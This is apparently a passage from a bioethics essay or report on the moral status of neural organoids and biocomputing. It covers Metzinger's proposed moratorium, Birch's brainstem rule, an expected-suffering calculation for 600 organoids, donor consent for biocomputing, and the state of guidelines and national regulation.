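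Metzinger wants a worldwide ban, lasting until 2050, on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He argues as follows:

1. People should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be huge and irreversible.
2. Artificial consciousness could lead to such an increase, because conscious machines might one day outnumber people.
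3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

Metzinger compares the danger to the evolution of nervous systems, which brought suffering into a world that had none and spread it to an enormous number of animals. He doesn't want engineers to start a second explosion of suffering. He would let the ban end early or continue beyond 2050, depending on what people learned in the meantime.

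In 2021 Metzinger was mainly concerned with artificial hardware. In *Applied ethics* (2025) he also discusses organoids that people build into computing systems. He calls them "postbiotic" because they are neither entirely artificial nor products of ordinary reproduction. He doesn't renew his call for a ban there, but a ban that covered organoids would certainly cover Kak's proposal, which aims directly at consciousness.

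The second step is weaker for tissue than for software. A company could copy a conscious program a million times in an afternoon, but an organoid takes months to grow and needs regular feeding. If tissue turned out to suffer, there would probably be more time to notice and fewer victims.

The phrase "knowingly risks" is also unclear. If researchers knowingly take a risk whenever they can't exclude consciousness, the ban would stop much medical work on assembloids. If the phrase requires definite evidence of danger, the ban might stop little besides projects like Kak's. Metzinger's 2025 article suggests the stricter reading, because he accepts Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's argument that even a risk well below 0.1% is too large to ignore.

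Metzinger acknowledges that research into how suffering works could produce the first artificial suffering. A ban might therefore block that research and prolong the ignorance used to justify the ban. But he wants more funding for research on the risk, and some of that research could use human volunteers who can report what they feel.

He has already proposed four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

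- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- Some of its states represent something bad for it, such as a frustrated desire.
- It can't recognize these states as mere representations and distance itself from them. Someone having a nightmare is in this position if they don't realize that they are dreaming.

Metzinger thinks all four conditions are necessary but doesn't claim that together they are enough. If he is right, an organoid that experienced colours but had no model of itself couldn't suffer. He would therefore prohibit deliberately creating even a rudimentary conscious self. Kak's article begins with a machine that is aware of itself, so his proposal seems to fall under that prohibition.

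*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's call for a ban depends on a category error. The paper describes the danger he fears as human-like suffering. But Metzinger thinks machines might suffer in ways people can't imagine, and his argument needs only the premise that the suffering would be bad for whoever had it.

### Birch's sentience candidates

Birch asks when the evidence is good enough that people ought to consider precautions. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions:

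- It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system.
- It is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design precautions.

A possibility is realistic if at least one reasonable, evidence-based theory supports it. Birch counts a wide range of theories as reasonable, from those that require parts of the cortex found only in primates to those on which the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, is enough, or even the corresponding structures in an insect.

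He leaves out theories that he thinks lack evidence, such as one that requires language. People who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. He also leaves out any theory based only on the number of neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of them, yet people born without one can develop otherwise normal minds despite problems with movement.

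Birch considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that might cause a sentience candidate to suffer without first asking which precautions would be proportionate. This obliges people to discuss precautions and reach a decision, but it is not a ban and does not require them to assume that the system is sentient.

By this standard, isolated cortical organoids are not yet sentience candidates. Birch's main reason is that they have no working brainstem. All the theories in his range agree that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working can no longer feel anything. The organoids' small size doesn't reassure him, because a bee is a sentience candidate with only about a million neurons.

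Birch therefore proposes the "brainstem rule". A neural organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial device that did the same job would also count. Containing brainstem cells is not enough. He allows that there may be other ways to become a candidate.

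He considers two responses to an organoid that is a candidate. Governments could ban that type of organoid, for a fixed period or indefinitely, while still allowing simpler ones. Or they could permit the research after an ethical review like the ones for animal experiments, in which scientists would have to explain why they couldn't use a simpler organoid. In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2020) had already proposed that neurological warning signs should trigger proportionate measures.

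This framework is easier to apply than Metzinger's ban because it gives laboratories something to look for. Its weak point is the list of reasonable theories. Birch excludes the full version of integrated information theory as too speculative, but the theory's supporters would say that he has excluded the one under which an organoid is most likely to count as conscious.

### Reasons to go ahead

Koplin and Savulescu think people have a moral duty to pursue brain organoid research because it could do so much good. Researchers have used organoids to study autism, schizophrenia and the damage the Zika virus does to developing brains. Sergiu Pasca's laboratory has used them to develop a potential treatment for a rare cause of autism and epilepsy, according to KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*. Another laboratory grows organoids from a patient's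 own brain tumour so that doctors can check whether a drug works on that tumour.

A second reason is that organoids could spare animals. Scientists have accepted for more than fifty years that they should replace, reduce and refine animal experiments, but Birch points out that the number of animals they use has risen sharply. Undark reports that in April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug-safety tests. If a society allows such tests on rats, which can certainly suffer, it would be inconsistent to forbid less harmful ones on organoids, which might be sentient but probably can't suffer.

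Koplin and Savulescu think that some experiments would be permissible even on conscious organoids. In their view, absolute rights against harm belong only to persons, and most people accept at least some harmful research on animals that are plainly conscious. They would allow research on potentially conscious organoids under six conditions:

- The purpose is important enough to outweigh the expected harm.
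- Tissue that isn't conscious wouldn't serve the purpose.
- The researchers use no more organoids than they need.
- The organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research requires.
- The design of the experiment keeps suffering to a minimum.
- The experiment causes no severe, long-term suffering, unless this is necessary for something critically important.

To meet the fourth condition, researchers might edit an organoid's genes to reduce its capacity for consciousness or pain, which would be the opposite of what Kak proposes.

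One objection to the comparison with animals is that existing animal research may itself be wrong. Koplin and Savulescu acknowledge that most philosophers who write about research animals want better protection for them. The comparison therefore shows that people should treat the two cases alike, which they could also do by restricting both.

Precaution also harms people if it delays a treatment. Żuradzki's *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* connects the debate with the problem of inductive risk, which is how much evidence to demand when a mistake in either direction could do harm. Someone who bans organoid research because of a remote possibility still has to justify the ban to patients whose treatment arrives ten years later as a result.

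These are good reasons to continue medical research with organoids, but they give Kak little support. Most of that research doesn't need conscious tissue, and a household machine would probably fail the first two of Koplin and Savulescu's conditions. Cooking dinner isn't important enough to justify much suffering, and engineers might well build a machine that does it without conscious tissue.

### Six hundred organoids

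Suppose a laboratory keeps 600 neural organoids, each with an estimated 0.1% chance of being sentient. The number of organoids is realistic, since Annie Kathuria told Undark that her laboratory was growing about 500 to 600. The 0.1% is invented for the example.

One way to decide is to multiply:

600 × 0.001 = 0.6 expected sentient organoids

That may sound like a little more than half an animal, but it can describe very different situations. If the organoids' chances were independent, like 600 separate lottery tickets, the probability that at least one was sentient would be about 45%:

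1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

But if all 600 came from the same recipe, either all or none of them would probably be sentient, because the main uncertainty is about which theory of sentience is true. There would then be a 99.9% chance that none could suffer and a 0.1% chance that all 600 could. The expected number that could suffer is 0.6 in both cases, but someone who particularly wants to avoid a disaster might be more worried by the second.

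To reach a decision, the laboratory also has to know what the alternative is. Suppose that the organoids would replace an experiment on 20 mice, that the mice are certainly sentient, and that every sentient subject would suffer equally. The better choice then depends on the estimated chance:

| Chance that each organoid is sentient | Expected sentient organoids | Option with less expected suffering |
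|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0006 | Organoids |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | Organoids |
| 3.3% | About 20 | Neither |
| 10% | 60 | Mice |

Nobody can measure this chance, because there is no way to count the sentient organoids in a batch. As in Chandaria and colleagues' model, the estimate depends mostly on how much weight someone gives to rival views. A person who gives 1% weight to theories that make sentience possible in the organoids, and thinks the organoids would have a 10% chance of being sentient if one of those theories were true, gets 0.1%. A colleague who puts the two numbers at 20% and 50% gets 10% and makes the opposite choice.

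Birch would first ask what kind of organoids they are rather than begin with the 0.1%, because he thinks nobody can put precise, agreed probabilities on an organoid's sentience. The laboratory would have to consider precautions for even one organoid with a working brainstem and cycles of sleep and waking, because it would be a sentience candidate. Isolated pieces of cortex aren't candidates, so the laboratory wouldn't have to take precautions for their sake.

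Birch's method avoids the made-up number, but it relies on a judgment about which theories are reasonable. If the full version of integrated information theory belonged on the list, all 600 organoids would probably have some consciousness, although the theory doesn't yet explain what makes an experience good or bad. The method would also give no weight to a million organoids that fell just short of being candidates, while multiplication would give them at least some.

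Koplin and Savulescu suggest a different threshold. Until there are better measures, they would treat an organoid as possibly conscious once its structure resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. They chose 20 weeks to be cautious, since some estimates put the beginning of consciousness at about 25 weeks. But this threshold is hard to apply to a piece of cortex without the rest of the brain.

Birch's question is the better place to start, because a laboratory can look for sleep cycles but can't measure whether the chance of sentience is 0.1%. The laboratory can then use the calculation to find how high that chance would have to be to change the decision. In the example, organoids are the better choice unless each one's chance of sentience is above about 3.3%. A review board can discuss whether the chance could plausibly be that high without agreeing on an exact figure.

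### Creating a being to do creative work

Unlike most medical research, Kak's proposal is meant to create consciousness. If it succeeded, the result would be a conscious being made to be useful to others.

It is hard to say whether making such a being would wrong it. People usually show that an action harmed someone by comparing that person's situation with what it would otherwise have been. This being wouldn't have existed without the engineers, so it has no alternative situation to compare with. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

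The difficulty doesn't excuse engineers who make a being whose life contains far more suffering than anything good. They have created someone for whom existence is bad, and they could have avoided this by doing nothing. As Metzinger notes, possible beings that never exist don't suffer, so not making the being wouldn't deprive it of anything.

If a conscious machine's life were pleasant on the whole, the engineers could better defend having made it, but not treating it badly afterwards. Suppose a couple have a child to get unpaid help in their shop. They can't justify keeping the child out of school by pointing out that it would otherwise never have been born. Once the child exists, they owe it what any parents owe a child. In the same way, the engineers could owe the machine decent treatment even if they did nothing wrong in making it.

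A being that understood its situation could also suffer from that knowledge. Metzinger imagines a conscious machine that thinks of itself as a subject and then discovers that its makers regard it as "a mere commodity". Tissue that felt only warmth or discomfort couldn't suffer in this way, but a being with the imagination to be a good novelist probably could.

An obvious answer is to design the being to enjoy its work. A sheepdog doesn't seem to resent herding sheep, although people bred it to want to herd. If the being loved solving its owner's problems, its work would make its life better, and nobody would have to force it.

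A being engineered to enjoy its work would be better off than one that hated it, but its enjoyment wouldn't amount to consent, because the engineers who chose what it wanted would also have determined whether it agreed. A being that enjoyed all its work might also never complain about work that was damaging it. To protect it, the engineers would have to let it dislike some tasks, and the owner would have to let it refuse them.

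Nobody chooses their first desires, as a defender could point out. Evolution made people like sugar, and parents teach their children to enjoy music. But parents are supposed to shape a child's tastes for the child's benefit, and children can grow up to reject those tastes. The maker of a contented worker would be shaping its desires for someone else's benefit.

Creative work makes this harder. If Roli and colleagues are right that changing goals help organisms find new uses for things, a being that only wanted to please its owner might be a poor inventor. But a being free to develop new interests might grow bored with the work. The engineers might then have to choose between reliable enjoyment and the flexibility that Kak wants.

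There is also a commercial reason to expect suffering rather than enjoyment. Metzinger warns that developers could find unavoidable suffering attractive if it made machines learn faster. If tissue more sophisticated than DishBrain's could feel, the feedback that improved its play might work because it was unpleasant.

Nobody knows how to grow tissue that enjoys something. Metzinger suggests machines that are conscious but don't identify with a self, so that they couldn't experience any suffering as their own. His proposal is for designed systems, and it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to tissue grown in a dish.

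The makers would also have to decide in advance how the experiment should end. Throwing away tissue that feels nothing is no different from throwing away any other cell culture. If the tissue can feel but has no idea of its own future, a painless end spares it further suffering but may also deprive it of pleasant experiences. Koplin and Savulescu think even a painless death can harm a self-conscious being, because such a being can have desires and ambitions for the future.

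The more fully Kak's proposal succeeded, the harder it would be to end the experiment. A being that wanted to finish a project would have a claim to go on living, and it would need nutrient fluid, equipment and staff for as long as it lived. A laboratory can find a home for a retired research dog, but it could hardly find one for a brain in an incubator. If the being were in severe pain that nobody could relieve, keeping it alive might be the greater wrong. The length of a three-year grant is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the being alive or let it die.

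### Hypothetical minds and actual patients

Some people think ethicists' concern is misplaced, because patients are waiting for treatments and laboratory animals are suffering now, while the tissue probably feels nothing. Ming, the researcher who grows organoids from patients' brain tumours, told KIOS that it is too soon to worry about conscious organoids, though she wants guidelines. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun is more immediately concerned about the animals that receive organoid transplants.

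This objection is partly correct, because public sympathy can be misplaced. Metzinger himself wrote in 2025 that the most immediate danger may be a widespread false belief that machines or engineered tissues are conscious. For example, the law professor Alta Charo expects people to think that the pain-pathway assembloid suffers merely because it contains a pain pathway. If that mistaken impression led to a ban, patients with chronic pain would lose useful research without benefiting any organoid.

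But concern for organoids doesn't have to reduce concern for animals. Under Birch's comparison with animal research, review boards have to take the suffering of mice more seriously, because they must weigh it against the mere possibility of suffering in the tissue. He also suggests banning some animal experiments once organoids can replace them.

Waiting until the problem is certain could also do harm. Hyun helped write guidelines on organoids about five years before the KIOS report, when he and his colleagues thought they could wait and see. He now says the field reached the point of concern rather quickly. It takes little effort to agree in advance that a laboratory should look for sleep cycles before it grows another 600 organoids with brainstems.

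The objection works best against people who would delay ordinary medical research because of a remote possibility. It doesn't help Kak, because he wants to make the hypothetical minds real, and they would need care and attention alongside the animals and patients.

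## Getting consent and oversight

A laboratory trying to build Kak's conscious tissue would face many rules about the source of its cells but very few about what it made with them. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, describes how these rules work in the UK.

### From the donor to the dish

Such a project would pass through five stages:

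1. **Source of the cells.** Embryo research needs a licence, but the embryo regulator's authority ends once researchers have turned the embryo into a stem-cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The researchers must deposit the line in the UK Stem Cell Bank, where a committee decides on requests to use it. If they reprogram adult skin or blood cells instead, the Human Tissue Authority licenses the places that take and store the sample. It has no authority over the resulting stem cells, because the law on human tissue excludes material that people create outside the body.
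2. **Donor consent.** A living adult has to agree personally. Most donors give broad consent, which covers a range of future research that the form doesn't specify.
3. **Committee review.** University ethics committees, biobanks and funders make their own decisions, without any national guidance on neural organoids. Some of them told the Nuffield Council that they don't always feel confident doing so.
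4. **Animal rules.** If the laboratory wants to put the tissue into a rat, it needs one licence for the premises, one for the researcher and one for the project. An animal welfare body has to review the project first.
5. **Commercial terms.** A company can patent an organoid made from reprogrammed adult cells, but not an invention that requires the destruction of human embryos. For an organoid grown from an existing embryonic line, the position is unclear.

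A project that used reprogrammed cells and kept them in a dish would avoid the fourth stage. At the other stages, nobody would have a legal duty to ask whether the tissue might feel anything.

UK law on animal experiments protects living vertebrates other than humans, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses. A rat with a human graft therefore has legal protection, but a human organoid would have none even if it could suffer. Birch and Browning have suggested extending the law to organoids.

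The rules for the rat are vague too. Official guidance from 2011 requires specialist scrutiny of experiments that might make an animal's brain work in a more "human-like" way, but doesn't define that term or mention organoids.

Even a project that uses no rats may use other animals, because many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel that comes from mouse tumour cells. By the Nuffield Council's figures, one mouse provides enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so a batch of 600 would take about three to nine mice.

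### Donors who didn't expect a computer

In July 2026, a group of researchers argued in *Nature* that these consent procedures are not good enough for computers made of neurons. According to Qazinform's summary of their case, *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, most of the cells came from people who volunteered tissue for medical or biological research. They probably expected to help patients rather than computer engineers, and the consent forms didn't clearly explain that their cells might end up in a commercial product.

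Broad consent is meant to cover unforeseen uses, but it still has limits. A donor who agrees to unspecified research has chosen not to hear about every project, and nobody could have listed today's uses ten years ago. But if I lend a neighbour my car for "whatever errands come up", I haven't agreed to let him enter it in a race. Similarly, a medical donor has agreed to uses like growing neurons to study epilepsy, but arguably not to growing them to sell computing time.

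The researchers also point to earlier cases in which scientists used samples in ways donors hadn't anticipated, which led to lawsuits and a loss of trust. They want independent committees for biocomputing, and they rank the ways of getting cells:

1. Make new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that isn't possible, go back to earlier donors and ask again.
3. If neither is feasible, let an independent ethics committee decide whether researchers may use the existing cells.

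H9, for example, is a widely used embryonic line that James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin derived in 1998. Under the first option, a company that wanted to build a computer would find a new donor instead of using H9. This is usually feasible, because a specialist laboratory can reprogram a volunteer's skin or blood cells, and suppliers sell kits to do it.

If the company needed H9 itself, though, for example to compare its results with decades of earlier work, it would have to trace the couple who donated the embryo after fertility treatment and ask them both. The Nuffield Council notes that records of who donated the tissue behind a cell line are often missing, and that tracing donors would be complex and costly. Some donors also don't want further contact.

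If the search failed, a committee would have to read the original consent form. A form that allowed only medical research would be a good reason to refuse. If the form allowed research of any kind, the committee would have to judge whether the couple could have had anything like a computer in mind.

The ranking therefore depends on how strictly people interpret "feasible". If it means "possible at a reasonable cost", hardly any new computing project would reach the committee, because a new donor is nearly always available. If it means "convenient", companies could go straight to the third option.

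The consent form for Kak's proposal would have to say that researchers will try to make the donor's neurons conscious. Someone who agrees to biocomputing, and is happy for their neurons to sort signals, might object strongly to this. An organoid has the same genes as its donor, and laboratories can keep it alive for years. Even a donor who agreed to the attempt would be consenting only to the use of the cells, and could not consent on behalf of a being that might come to exist.

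### Better consent forms

Broad consent has two main alternatives. With tiered consent, donors choose among types of use, for instance by ticking separate boxes for medical research, transplants into animals and computing. With dynamic consent, researchers stay in touch with donors, who can change their choices as new uses come up.

Dynamic consent gives donors more control, but it costs more and requires contact that some of them don't want. A tiered consent form seems the better choice for biocomputing. This use is now foreseeable, so the form can name it, and a donor who doesn't mind can tick every box. The bank would then have to track which uses are allowed for each cell line.

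Neither form makes it easy to withdraw. Donors may have a right to change their minds, but they may be unable to exercise it once researchers have turned the sample into a cell line and sent it to other laboratories. An honest form would state when withdrawal stops being possible.

Consent forms also have to address mistaken fears. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), from the Asilomar Conference, discusses donors who worry that an organoid might keep some of their memories. This is implausible because the cells come from skin or blood and form new connections in the dish. But a donor who believes it may refuse to donate, so a sentence explaining this would be worthwhile.

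### What donors and the public accept

There is little evidence on public attitudes. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a US study by the sociologist John Evans in which some participants thought donors kept a metaphysical connection to organoids grown from their cells. Some were also uneasy about putting human organoids into animals, and support tended to be lower when the animals were described as "humanised".

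In a public engagement exercise in several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent and clear information about who owns the tissue and who profits. In a 2017 British exercise on human tissue in general, some participants saw such restrictions as a barrier to taking part. According to Qazinform, donors are most concerned about brain organoids when the use is commercial.

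People also see reasons to support the research. Studies outside the UK suggest that using fewer laboratory animals could be an important one.

Interviews and discussion groups are good for finding out why people object, but they can't show how many would refuse. The answers may also differ between countries, and nobody has yet done such a study of neural organoids with the British public. It would be especially useful to ask people about tissue that engineers were deliberately trying to make conscious, since we can infer little about that from approval of medical organoids.

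### Guidelines that ask for a report

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the most influential guidelines. They aren't law, but many funders require or encourage researchers to follow them, and journals check whether submitted papers comply. They sort research into types that scientists only have to report, types that need specialist review, and types that nobody should do.

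According to the Asilomar Conference, organoids in a dish belong to the first group, however complex they are. The Nuffield Council reports that the 2025 version of the guidelines finds no current evidence of problems such as "consciousness or pain perception", and advises researchers only to be aware of issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as scientists join several together. It sets no threshold at which a researcher who suspected that an assembloid could feel pain should stop.

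The society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. The 2021 version didn't fully cover assembloids, which have since become much more complex. Some participants at Asilomar also doubted that a society of stem-cell scientists has the expertise to judge questions about sentience.

In the same year, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on neural organoids, transplants and chimeras, which are organisms or tissues that combine cells from different individuals or species. It analysed the ethical and social issues known at the time, but it is only advisory, so it doesn't require laboratories to get anyone's permission. It also predates the pain-pathway assembloid and the five-year-old organoids. The academies write such reports only when someone funds them, and participants at Asilomar warned that there may never be another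 on this subject.

### The meeting at Asilomar

In November 2025, Sergiu Pasca, Paola Arlotta and others called in *Science* for a permanent international effort to monitor and guide this research. The same month, Pasca hosted a three-day meeting at Asilomar in California, where scientists discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

The participants included scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers, among them Stanislas Dehaene, Peter Godfrey-Smith and editors from *Nature* and *Science*. KIOS reports that scientists and patient advocates tended to emphasize finding cures quickly, while bioethicists were more likely to talk about safeguards, including donor consent. Families affected by severe autism, Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions made clear they didn't want the research to slow down, but wanted to be confident that it was responsible.

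The group agreed on three urgent needs:

- Somebody should monitor the field continuously. At present, nobody even knows how much research on neural organoids is going on.
- Researchers and the public should communicate better.
- Guidance should anticipate the main ethical problems instead of reacting to each one.

Participants did not agree on who should oversee the field, who should pay for the oversight, or how to get people to follow the guidance. Most working groups wanted something "light touch" and voluntary. Participants also did not agree on what donors should have to consent to. Hank Greely told Undark that most people seemed to like the idea of "something looking at this field", but he saw no obvious consensus on what the something should be or what "looking at" meant.

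Some participants proposed review triggers, meaning combinations of size, complexity and function that would require a full ethical review instead of a simple report. These would fill the biggest gap in the ISSCR guidelines, but the meeting's plan leaves the thresholds to a separate academic discussion. Over two to three years, scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, funders and others would draft guidelines on animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, communication and medical treatments, with a small team guiding the process. They generally wouldn't wait for the academic discussion to finish.

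This order makes sense for most organoid research, because animals can already suffer and donors are already signing consent forms. But the first international guidelines might include little about a laboratory trying to create consciousness.

### National rules

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes laws in the UK, Germany, the United States and China, none of which regulates possible consciousness in neural tissue. China comes closest. Its official ethics guidelines from April 2025 are, as far as the Council knows, the first anywhere to focus on organoids.

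| Country | Rules on the cells | Rules on an organoid in a dish | Possible consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Laws cover embryos and donated tissue, but not the use of the cell lines | No specific law or guidance | No specific rule |
| Germany | Only embryonic lines from before May 2007, with no such limit on reprogrammed cells | The national academy considers existing rules adequate | No specific rule |
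| United States | Conditions on embryonic cells in federally funded research | Largely unregulated at federal level if the cells are reprogrammed | No specific rule |
| China | Stricter storage and sharing, with dynamic consent | Review by specialized ethics committees | Guidelines call for monitoring but set no threshold |

Under the Chinese guidelines, researchers should watch for signs of emerging consciousness using several methods, including recordings of electrical activity and other biological markers. This is more than any other country asks, but there is no validated test for consciousness in organoids, so a laboratory could record brain-like waves every week and still not know what result should make it stop.

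The Nuffield Council advises the British government not to pass a law on organoids yet. It argues that organoids are models of parts of the brain, not brains, and that a law written for one technology could soon be out of date. For now, it recommends shared guidance, better records, a review of consent forms and research on public opinion. It also asks the government to plan how it could regulate new biotechnologies quickly if needed.

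The Council also suggests a framework for identifying tissue that might become sentient, which could trigger a mandatory review. The reviewers might consider how complex the tissue is, whether it interacts with an environment, and the researchers' aim. The aim of Kak's project would presumably be enough to trigger a review.

I find the case against a general law convincing, because nearly all current research has nothing to do with creating consciousness. That case is weaker against a narrow law requiring a licence for deliberate attempts to make conscious tissue. Such a law wouldn't affect most medical research, and it wouldn't depend on a test for consciousness, since the regulator would look at the project's purpose. But a company could avoid needing a licence by describing the same project as research into adaptive computing.

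### Companies that sell access to neurons

Most existing oversight depends on academics' need for grants and publications, which lets funders and journals insist on an ethics review. Participants at Asilomar hoped to use the same incentives to enforce new guidance. These incentives would have much less effect on a company funded by investment and sales.

Access to living neurons is already fairly cheap. The Nuffield Council reports that Cortical Labs sells its CL1 for about $35,000, and that FinalSpark charges around $1,000 a month for remote use of its cultures and gives selected research groups free access. FinalSpark's users don't have to disclose what they intend to do with the organoids. A university researcher who rents time may have to answer to a committee at their own institution, but a private customer may not.

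Spichak (2026) describes a biocomputing laboratory at Johns Hopkins University where an ethicist sits in on the work. An ethicist who hears about an experiment during planning can raise a problem before the team grows the tissue. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark also work with bioethicists, but no law requires a company to do so or to follow the advice.

The tissue in today's devices is probably too simple to suffer, so the more immediate issue is whether the donors agreed to this use. Tissue banks can refuse to supply cells for purposes the donors didn't accept. The Nuffield Council recommends that British banks turn down foreign requests that fall short of UK legal or ethical standards. A company can bypass the banks by recruiting its own donors, but it can then ask them explicitly for consent, which is what the researchers in *Nature* want.

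Companies could also ask customers to state the purpose of each experiment and keep a record of how they stimulated the tissue. This would take little extra work, since the customers already send their instructions through the company's software. If somebody later found good evidence that a certain kind of culture could suffer, the company would at least know which experiments to stop.
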